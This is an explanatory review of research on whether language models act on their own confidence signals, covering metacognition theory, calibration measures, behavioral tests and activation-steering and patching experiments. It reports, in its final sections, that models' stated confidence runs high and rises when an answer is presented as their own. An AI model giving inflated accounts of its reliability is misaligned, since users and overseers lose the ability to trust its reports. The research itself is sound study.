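# Whether language models use their self-monitoring signals for control and adaptation

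## What is a self-monitoring signal, and what counts as using one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The computation that produces an answer also produces information about that answer, including some indication of whether it is right. A self-monitoring signal is anything in the model's internal numbers or output that carries information about the model's own state. Researchers study how accurate these signals are and, separately, whether anything uses them.

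Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Kazakhstan and has an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It might answer regardless of that estimate, reply that it does not know, or, if it has a search tool, look up the answer.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Suppose each city name is a single token, and the model gives Almaty 0.40, Astana 0.35 and all other tokens a combined 0.25. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it outputs "Almaty". To compute the probabilities, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Gemma 3 27B, the open Google model that Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026)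 studied in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, has 62 layers and uses 5,376 numbers per token.

One way to measure the model's confidence is to read it from the probabilities, which here gives 0.40. (For an answer several tokens long, researchers combine the tokens' probabilities, often by averaging their logarithms.) The other way is to ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. The model generates this stated confidence token by token like any other text, so it doesn't have to match the 0.40 and may well be 90.

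### Monitoring and control

The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognition into an object-level, which does the work, such as recalling a capital, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object-level about how the work is going. In control, information flows the other way, and the meta-level makes the object-level start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Speaking gives you no information about the other end of the line, so a system that controls still needs a separate channel for monitoring.

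Nelson and Narens described a human version of the trivia case. People take less time to judge whether they could recall an answer than to recall it, and Nelson and Narens proposed that this quick feeling of knowing determines whether people begin to search their memory at all. Such a signal can affect behavior even when it is inaccurate. In one of their experiments, people used their confidence to decide when to stop studying. They studied each item until they were sure of a perfect score on the coming test, but then recalled only 49%.

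Since the two are separate, they can come apart. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" monitor that has information about a system and no influence over it, like a time traveller forbidden to alter history. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applies the same idea to language models and distinguishes three cases:

- Monitoring without control: some signal separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the model answers everything regardless.
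- Control without monitoring: the model follows a blanket policy, such as declining nearly every question, whatever its chance of being right.
- Coupled monitoring and control: the model declines more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) treats monitoring without control as the remaining problem for agents, which are models that take actions as well as write text. The problem is that an agent may have signals about its own reliability but fail to use them when making choices.

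One of Cacioli's tasks applies a scoring rule to the trivia case. Before answering, the model chooses one of three options. It can answer directly, for full credit if right and nothing if wrong. It can ask for a hint, which halves the credit, or decline and receive a quarter of the credit for certain. If *p* is its chance of being right unaided and *q* its chance with the hint, the expected credit for the three options is *p*, *q*/2 and 1/4. Declining is therefore the best option only when *p* is below 1/4 and *q* is below 1/2. At *p* = 0.40, as for Kazakhstan, the hint is worth requesting only if it raises *q* above 0.80. A model whose monitoring and control are coupled will switch options as these chances change.

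When a model never switches, its choices alone do not show what has gone wrong. Cacioli reads constant commitment to answers as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with having no signal at all. Telling these apart requires looking for the signal elsewhere, for instance in the token probabilities or the activations.

### Who acts on the signal, and does the signal cause the action?

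Use of the signal is external if a separate program acts on it, for example by reading the 0.40 and sending the question to a search engine. It is internal if the model itself acts on it, for example by calling the search tool because its estimate is low. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a clear case of external use. A harness, which is code wrapped around the model, asks the model for a feeling-of-knowing judgment before each problem and another judgment after each attempt. A learned rule in the harness, rather than the model, then decides whether to stop, try again or combine several attempts.

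*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) does not draw this boundary. It defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them, and it recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose its inner workings. Testing the whole system is a sensible way to find out whether a product works, but it does not show whether the model would still hold back without the harness. Burnell and colleagues concede that, under this approach, the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on the harness around it.

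Internal use is also hard to establish, because a signal can correlate with behavior without affecting it. Suppose a model tends to decline questions about obscure places, and its token-probability confidence is low on the same questions. Training may have taught the model to decline whenever a question names a little-known place, without using its confidence. A model *uses* a signal if changing the signal while keeping the question the same would change the model's behavior. Testing this requires altering the signal inside the running model. Kumaran and colleagues found places in Gemma's activations that predicted whether it would endorse its own answer but had no detectable effect on whether it did.

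### First-order and second-order signals

Some self-monitoring signals cannot be used for certain tasks, even in principle. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) makes this argument using a model of how a person judges a simple choice, such as whether something on a screen is moving left or right.

Write *d* = −1 for left and *d* = 1 for right. The person receives a noisy internal sample *X*<sub>act</sub>, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *d* and variance σ², and answers "right" if the sample is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the answer matches *d*. In a first-order account, one sample drives both the answer and the confidence. If left and right are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

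confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2|*X*<sub>act</sub>|/σ²</sup>),

which can never fall below 0.5. Say the true direction is left, σ is 1, and noise produces a sample of +0.05. The person answers "right", wrongly, with confidence 0.52. That is close to a pure guess. But the person cannot conclude that "left" is more likely, because a sample favouring "left" would have produced the answer "left".

A second-order account adds another sample, *X*<sub>conf</sub>, that is only partly correlated with the one behind the answer. The person now judges their own choice much as they would judge someone else's, by combining this new evidence with what they know about how reliable the chooser is. With σ = 1 for both samples and no correlation between them, an *X*<sub>conf</sub> of −2 lowers confidence in the answer "right" to about 0.09, so the person catches the mistake. If the samples are equally noisy and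 perfectly correlated, the second adds no information and the person can no longer detect errors.

Kumaran and colleagues apply this to language models, with token probabilities as the first-order signal. Under greedy decoding, the chosen answer always has the highest probability, so they argue that a purely first-order system has no basis for concluding that it erred. In the Kazakhstan example, a system with only the probabilities 0.40 and 0.35 has no reason to prefer Astana to Almaty.

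This needs some care, since trivia questions have more than two possible answers. First-order confidence can then drop well below 0.5, and a model that declined everything under 0.5 would decline this one. So a first-order signal is enough for *declining*. It can even support the conclusion that the answer is more likely wrong than right. What it cannot supply is a reason to prefer some other answer, which is what correcting a mistake requires. (The argument also leans on greedy decoding. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will sometimes pick one that the model ranked third, and the original probabilities would expose the slip.)

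Kumaran and colleagues explain how a second-order signal might arise by comparing it to the difference between recall and recognition. A person can blurt out an answer and realise on hearing it that it is wrong. Similarly, once a model has written its answer, its computation at later tokens can use both the question and the complete answer to assess how well they fit. The researchers report evidence of such a signal in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small models by 2026 standards.

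Error detection does not by itself prove that a separate evaluator exists. Fleming and Daw describe an intermediate, "postdecisional" account, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice and adds to the same running total, which is enough to produce a change of mind. A model that catches its own error has therefore used something beyond the signal that chose the answer, but this could be further processing of the same kind.

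### Privileged access

A signal can be informative without being private. For example, anyone who reads the Kazakhstan question might guess that models get it wrong. Privileged access means having information about a model's state that nobody could recover from the input text alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an illustration. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them. The paper's strict definition for language models requires that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity, and that the model can access it because its internal states encode it.

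In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) prefer a comparative test. The model's way of getting the information must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model can still pass this test if an outsider could extract the same fact from its activations, as long as that analysis takes more computation.

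Control can be useful without privileged access. A model that declines questions because they look obscure is using public information, and it may do quite well. However, it will still answer questions that look easy but that it gets wrong, and a private signal would be useful in those cases.

### What authors mean by "introspection"

Researchers disagree about the word "introspection" more than about any of the terms above. Some apply it to any accurate self-report with the right causal history, while others apply it only to reports that come from a representation of the model's own representations.

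*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives a permissive definition of introspection, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. One example involves temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, running at a low temperature, correctly inferred from the style of its own replies that the setting was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection.

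Song and colleagues object that the same definition would cover a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and announces a fever. They also tested four later models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. Whatever the actual sampling temperature, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it from the same text.

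*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's self-report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes the temperature example and other cases where a model reads its own earlier output. The report must also derive from a representation of the state, and not simply put the state into words. For example, if an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is inclined to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it could answer "I am thinking about love" because of that inclination alone. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

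Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a system can report on an internal state without monitoring it as such. Every computation in a language model runs over its activations, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable and causally connected to the state, but the rule would not monitor the state as such. Introspection in their strong sense requires privileged access and "second-order computation", meaning representations that are about other representations. This is a stricter requirement than Fleming and Daw's sense of "second-order", because a signal that evaluates whether "Almaty" fits the question can disagree with the first-order signal and still be about Almaty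 rather than the model.

Part of this dispute is about what the word "introspection" means. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for instance, uses it for reports that depend causally on internal states and are unavailable to third parties without special access. The paper explicitly makes no claim to introspection in the stronger sense.

None of these notions presupposes consciousness. Monitoring and control concern what information a system carries and what that information changes. Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid implying consciousness, and Lindsey sets subjective experience aside. In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues against using the word "introspection" for current models, because they lack a persisting subject whose states the reports could describe and because functional self-monitoring occurs in many systems that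 nobody thinks introspect. Even if the word doesn't apply, a model can still decline a question because its estimated chance of being right is low.

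## How can researchers test whether a signal is reliable and whether it is used?

Researchers test separately whether a signal tracks a model's accuracy and whether the model's behavior depends on it, because either can be true without the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten trivia questions, states 70% confidence each time and gets seven right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy, and this model's calibration is perfect. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the *N* answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, *n*<sub>b</sub>:

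ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

All ten answers fall into one bin here. Accuracy and confidence are both 0.7 in that bin, so the ECE is zero.

The 70% confidence is still useless for choosing which questions to decline, because a cutoff at 70% or lower lets all ten answers through and a higher one blocks all ten. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, make the same point about a person who rates every answer at 50%. They also describe a badly calibrated person who gives 41% to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one. A cutoff between those two numbers would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

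What the second person has is discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. The model that always reports 70% has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. The person with 0.41 and 0.40 scores 1. For something in between, take three right answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". That curve plots, for every possible cutoff, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it.)

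Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) use a standard repair called temperature scaling. They divide the model's raw scores for the answer options by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and choose the constant that minimises ECE on 1,000 separate questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the best constant was 4.1, which flattens the probabilities a great deal. They add that scaling cannot change AUROC because it preserves the order of the confidence values. That is exactly true with two options but only roughly true with the four they used. If a model splits its probability evenly between two of the four options, its confidence stays at 0.50 however much the scaling flattens it. If its confidence on another question is 0.69, with the rest spread evenly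 over the other three options, a constant of 2 lowers that confidence to 0.46, so the second question now ranks below the first.

### Measures from signal detection

AUROC also tends to rise when the task gets easier, so it is a poor way to compare a strong model with a weak one. Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells two states of the world apart.

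Take the earlier case of someone judging whether something on a screen moves left or right. Answering "right" is a hit if the motion is rightward and a false alarm if it is leftward. Sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the internal samples centre on −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the hit rate is 0.84, the false-alarm rate is 0.16 and *d*′ is 2, the distance between the two centres.

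Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, advise against applying the same formula to confidence, with "high confidence when right" as the hit and "high confidence when wrong" as the false alarm. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, and confidence in right and wrong answers doesn't have that shape even when the evidence behind the answers does.

They prefer meta-*d*′, the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. An ideal observer's confidence makes full use of the evidence behind the answer. With *d*′ = 2, such an observer gets 84% of trials right and has an AUROC of about 0.80. If the noise doubles, *d*′ falls to 1 and the same observer gets 69% right, with an AUROC of about 0.66. The observer's self-monitoring is just as good as before, but more of the right answers are lucky guesses, which no monitor could tell from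 unlucky ones. The ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′, called metacognitive efficiency, is 1 in both cases. A ratio of 0.7 would mean that 30% of the evidence was lost between the answer and the confidence rating.

The ratio can also exceed 1. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), this means that confidence draws on more than the information used to produce the answer, as a second-order signal would.

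Meta-*d*′ is awkward to apply to language models, though. Fleming and Lau assume that trials are roughly equal in difficulty, but trivia questions vary widely. Open-ended answers have no obvious false-alarm rate, and Liu and colleagues note that these methods generally need restricted answer formats. The ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ also becomes erratic when *d*′ is near zero. AUROC works for any task with right and wrong answers, so it remains useful as long as researchers report accuracy alongside it.

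### Testing behavior instead of reports

In a variant of the ten-question example, the model's token-probability confidence is 0.9 on the seven answers it gets right and 0.2 on the three it gets wrong, so the AUROC is 1. The model is allowed to decline questions, but it answers all ten. It would still score very well on every measure described so far, because those measures compare confidence with accuracy and don't include the model's choice to answer or decline.

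Cacioli measures the missing part. After each answer, the model chooses to keep or withdraw it, and then to bet or not bet on it. The key number is

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

The model in the example scores 0. It would score 1 if it withdrew exactly its three wrong answers, and 0 if it withdrew all ten answers. Among models released in 2026, the average delta was 39 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

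Ackerman objects to simply asking a model whether it is unsure, because language models have been trained on vast amounts of human writing, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts, and can produce convincing introspective text by matching patterns. Animal researchers study subjects that can't report anything, and their solution also works for language models.

In an opt-out test, the animal can take a memory test for a large reward or skip it for a small, certain one. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes such a test, in which the monkeys were more accurate on trials they chose to take than on trials they were forced to take. The forced trials are essential for comparison, because the two accuracies would be the same if the monkeys skipped at random. In a wagering test, the animal makes its choice after answering. *Are there Metacognitivists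 in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys picked out a picture they had seen before and then touched one of two icons. One icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing otherwise, while the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers.

Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments on people go further, because they measure each link separately. Seventy-one students took a 60-question general-knowledge test, answering everything and rating their confidence. They then took it again with permission to skip questions. One group gained a shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The other group lost ten shekels for each wrong answer. The researchers could then compute three things:

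- how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones;
- how closely the decision to answer followed confidence;
- where each person set the cutoff.

Students' decisions to answer followed their confidence very closely. On the version of the test where they produced their own answers, the rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) between confidence and answering averaged 0.97, compared with 0.87 between confidence and being right. Their confidence cutoff for answering also changed with the payoffs. Answering is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 0.50 in the first group, and when *p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.91, in the second. The students' estimated cutoffs averaged 0.61 and 0.84, respectively.

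In their next experiment, people relied on their confidence even when it was a poor guide to whether they were right. The experiment included questions like the capital of Australia, which many people confidently answer with "Sydney". On these questions, the correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.26, compared with 0.90 on ordinary questions, but the correlation between confidence and choosing to answer was still 0.88. So even if a model acts on its confidence, researchers still have to test whether that confidence is reliable.

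Ackerman built two games on the same principle for language models. In the Delegate Game, the model sees a record of a teammate's earlier answers, then decides whether to answer each question itself or hand it over, aiming to maximise the team's score. If the teammate gets 60% right, the model should hand over any question it has less than a 60% chance of answering correctly. In the Second Chance Game, the model gets a question it has answered before, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. Since models sometimes change their answers because the wording around a question changed, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the model is told that its earlier answer "was lost in transmission". A model that changes its answer on 20% of questions in the neutral version and 60% in the real one has achieved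 half of the possible 80-point increase.

Monkeys and students want the food or money they can earn in these tests, whereas the points in a model's prompt are only more text. The model's training favors answering regardless of the scoring rule, so it might never decline to answer, even if its signal is reliable.

### Ruling out other explanations

A model that declines selectively may be reacting to obscure topics rather than to its own confidence. Animal studies faced the same problem. Monkeys decline more memory tests after long delays, but they may simply have learned a rule about delays. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that they also tended to decline when experimenters had given them nothing to remember, which a rule about delays would not predict.

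With language models, researchers usually rely on regression. Kumaran and colleagues first recorded each model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, so that the option could not affect the measurement. They then offered the option and modelled the log-odds of declining:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>C</sub> × confidence + β<sub>D</sub> × difficulty + …

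The remaining terms were a score for how well a search could retrieve relevant text and ten numbers summarising the question's wording and topic. If β<sub>C</sub> stays large with these terms included, confidence predicts whether the model declines to answer even among questions that are alike on every other measure.

The intercept, β<sub>0</sub>, captures a model's general reluctance to decline. If β<sub>0</sub> = 3.5, β<sub>C</sub> = −5 and the other terms are ignored, the model declines 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.5, half the time at 0.7 and 27% of the time at 0.9. A more reluctant model has a lower β<sub>0</sub>, which moves the halfway point to a lower confidence without changing the slope. Reluctance becomes hard to separate from the effect of confidence when a model hardly ever declines, because its decisions barely vary. Kumaran and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 70B from their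 analysis because it declined only 4% of the time. Ackerman likewise found models that rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record.

Ackerman's controls included the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For some models, they also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, which captures a general sense that a question is hard. A partial correlation removes the variation that these features predict in both the confidence measure and the decision, then correlates what is left.

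If researchers use a model's correctness as a stand-in for its confidence, a low correlation could mean that the model ignores its signal or that the signal is poor. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the answer probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. This comes closer to testing whether the model used whatever signal it had.

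Controls can remove too little, because researchers can only include features they thought to measure. They can also remove too much. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, scored a question's difficulty by the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered it correctly with the options shuffled. For GPT-4o itself, this score overlaps heavily with confidence, so controlling for it is a demanding test. Even with a perfect set of controls, the result is still only a correlation.

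### Reading and changing activations

A probe is the simplest tool for looking inside a model without changing it. Researchers record the activations **a** at one layer and token while the model answers many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and fit weights **w** so that **w** · **a** predicts the label. They then test the probe on new questions and compare the result with chance. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point and easy to extract. But the probe's weights are not part of the model, so this does not show that any later computation in the model extracts the information. Liu and colleagues cite work on predicting task difficulty in which the predictive information was present inside the model but often did not change its behavior.

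Steering changed how often Gemma 3 27B declined to answer questions. Kumaran and colleagues took cases where the model had answered correctly despite having the option to decline, and picked 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They balanced the groups so that neither favored a particular option number, then took the difference between the groups' average activations as a direction **v**. On 500 other questions, they added a multiple of **v** or −**v** to the activations at a chosen layer. As they had predicted, the model declined less often with **v** and more often with −**v** than it did without steering.

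A result like this supports the claim that behavior depends on something along that direction, but it doesn't establish that the something is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted their cases by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to the decline option. The direction may therefore contain an inclination to decline, which would also produce the result. Comparing it with random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but not what **v** represents. A direction built from prompts without a decline option would be more informative. Singh and colleagues also point out that steering that changes behavior shows that a representation has causal effects, not that the model has introspective access to it.

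With patching, researchers don't have to choose a direction. They run the model on one question where it is confident and another where it isn't, then copy the activations at one layer and token from the confident run into the other. Suppose the model declines to answer with probability 0.10 in the confident run and 0.70 in the other, and patching lowers the 0.70 to 0.25. The patch has removed 0.45 of the 0.60 difference, or 75%. This shows that most of the difference in behavior can be transferred through that one layer and token. But patching copies everything stored there, including the topic of the question, so the two questions should be as similar as possible except in how confident the model is.

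Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. Researchers can set activations to zero, set them to their average over many questions, or delete a single direction **v** from an activation **a** by replacing **a** with **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**, where **v** has length 1. If the model's decisions to decline questions stop tracking its accuracy while its other performance stays intact, then it needed that information. If everything gets worse, the ablation may have broken the model. Zeroing is especially likely to do this because it can create states that never occur normally. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since it may also carry the same information elsewhere.

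Mediation analysis tries to split an effect into routes. Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know whether steering changed the model's confidence or changed the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Let *X* be the steering strength, *M*<sub>1</sub> the shift in probability from the decline option to the best answer, and *M*<sub>2</sub> the change in how often the model declines at a given confidence. They fitted

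*M*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*X*,  *M*<sub>2</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>*X*,  log-odds of declining = *c*′*X* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>.

The effect through confidence is *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub>, the effect through the rule is *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>, and *c*′ is the remaining effect of *X*. The experimenters set *X*, so its total effect is causal. They did not set *M*<sub>1</sub> or *M*<sub>2</sub>, so dividing the total effect into these parts requires assuming that nothing else affects both a mediator and the decision.

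A more specific problem with *M*<sub>1</sub> is that it measures the change in the probability gap between the decline option and the best answer. Under greedy decoding, Gemma declines exactly when the decline option is more probable, so finding that a large share of the effect runs through *M*<sub>1</sub> is close to restating that the output changed. Confidence read from an earlier layer, before the model settles on an output, would be a better mediator.

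### Controls for claims of self-report

These methods can show that a model uses a signal, but researchers need additional controls to support claims that a model *reports* on its own states. Singh and colleagues describe two such controls.

One test compares the model's reports with the predictions of a classifier that sees only the input. Suppose a model correctly says whether its activations are high or low along some direction. If the direction tracks a property of the text, such as whether the text describes something unethical, the model could get the answer from the text. Singh and colleagues therefore train a simple classifier on the model's input embeddings, the numbers assigned to each token before the first layer combines information across tokens. If the classifier matches the model's accuracy, as it did for one well-known kind of activation report, the reports are not evidence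 of privileged access, though the model may still have it. A model that beats the classifier proves little, because a stronger classifier given the same text might still match it.

Researchers also shuffle the labels before training a probe, which yields an arbitrary direction unconnected to the text's meaning. A model could still report on that direction if it could read its own activations, but not by relying on what the text means.

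The other control is a condition in which first-order and second-order accounts predict different behavior. In concept-injection experiments, researchers steer a model towards a concept on some trials and ask whether it notices. "My activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are both true on those trials and both false on the rest, so researchers can't tell from accuracy which one the model is detecting. Singh and colleagues add trials where the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with the concept, but its activations are not steered. A general detector of oddity would flag both these trials and the injected ones, whereas a model that tracks interventions on its activations would flag only the injected ones. Singh and colleagues concede that a system without second-order computation might also pass.

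## Where does a model's stated confidence come from, and how far can it be trusted?

Suppose a model has answered "Almaty" when asked for Kazakhstan's capital, and the user then asks how sure it is. According to the just-in-time hypothesis, the model works out its confidence at that moment by going back over the question and the answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer while producing it, stores the result in its activations, and looks it up when asked. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both hypotheses on Gemma 3 27B and repeated most of the experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

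### The token after the answer

The main prompt contains a question, the answer Gemma gave in an earlier run, and a newline. The request for a rating comes only after these, and the rating must be one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with "Confidence:", and the model's next token begins its rating.

Language models move information between tokens through an operation called attention, which lets the activations at a token depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The newline comes after the complete answer and before the first word of the request, so a confidence signal at the newline can't be a response to the request. A signal at the final colon would fit either hypothesis.

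The inference is slightly weaker because Gemma reads its answer here instead of writing it. Kumaran and colleagues reply that a model computes the same activations whether it reads or writes a text, which is true if everything before the answer is also the same. But the prompt in the earlier run opened with the confidence instructions, so the preceding text differed. The experiments therefore show that a signal forms after the answer is complete and before any request for confidence, in a prompt that presents the answer as the model's own. It is reasonable to extrapolate that the signal also forms whenever a model writes an answer.

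### Evidence that the model stores its confidence

The first experiment used steering. The researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 it had rated "No chance". They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 200 other questions. At the newline, this raised or lowered the ratings, most strongly at layers 21–25 of 62. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30–35, as expected if the model stores confidence first and retrieves it afterwards. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline, or at the colon before the answer, where the model computes its probabilities for the first answer token. If stated confidence were just a readout of the signal that chose the answer, steering at that colon should have changed it.

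The researchers next used patching. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other questions, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one token and layer at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered nothing. Restoring the final colon at late layers recovered nearly everything, as expected, because those activations directly determine the output. In the reverse experiment, called noising, they overwrote the newline with an average over confident and unconfident trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, and the effect again peaked at layer 25.

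All of this would also happen if the newline stored only the answer, "Almaty", and later layers evaluated it. The swap experiment tests that possibility by inserting the newline's activations from a question where Gemma was unsure into a run where it was confident. The confidence rating dropped, even though the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed, and the opposite swap raised it. These swaps had a larger effect than swaps between questions with similar confidence, which served as a control for the disruption any foreign activations cause. So the newline holds a signal of high or low confidence that has the same meaning across unrelated questions.

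The last experiment blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace the route the information takes. Blocking the final colon from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token, so confidence does not seem to be computed at the colon directly from the question and answer. Blocking the colon from the newline had no effect, but the full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the two, and these can pass the information along. With a minimal prompt that asked for a single digit, blocking the colon from the newline changed 21% of ratings, with a peak at layers 30–36. Blocking the newline from the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22–28.

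Those intermediate tokens are a problem for the cached retrieval account, because they come after the request and the model could use them to evaluate the answer then. Another result with the full prompt gives an idea of how much they could contribute. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked every later token's access to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they left only the newline's access intact, 40% still changed. The newline evidently relays a good part of the information, and the rest reaches the rating through other tokens. The researchers call cached retrieval the dominant mechanism, not the only one.

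The pattern held in Qwen, where steering was weaker, and for Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral, which reasons at length before answering, patching and swapping the newline worked, but noising it had no effect. Probes found about as much information on confidence at the end of the reasoning as at the newline, so the model could probably do without the newline's copy.

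### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal is just a summary of token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something else, though the 38% is hard to interpret exactly. Layer 40 is well above the layers where interventions on the newline worked best, so the figure may include information that didn't affect the rating. The six summaries also describe only the answer the model gave. They leave out the probabilities of rival answers, such as the 0.35 for Astana, which a first-order signal could also use.

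The timing of a model's confidence judgment may also depend on the type of question. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma multiple-choice questions and found that activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 20% for open-ended trivia. A model that sees the options can start evaluating them before it picks one.

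On the trivia questions, the average log-probability of Gemma's answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71), even though stated confidence is the richer signal. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12.

### Why stated confidence runs high

Kadavath and colleagues reported an early and fairly optimistic result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability the model assigned to "true" as its confidence. Later researchers found that models lose much of their calibration in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

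*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured this loss in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Post-training raised the ECE of their token probabilities by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. For Gemma 3 27B, the two together raised the ECE from 0.10 to 0.25.

They then showed each model the same answer both as its own reply and as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points with Kadavath's method, 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "very high". The text of the answer was identical, so the difference can't reflect evidence about whether it was right. The result also suggests an easy remedy, presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for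 a rating.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B that raise stated confidence. They collected questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one. They kept the cases where stated confidence was much lower for the correct answer and traced the drop through the network. It came mostly from a small group of components in the middle and late layers, and this group was largely the same across question sets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

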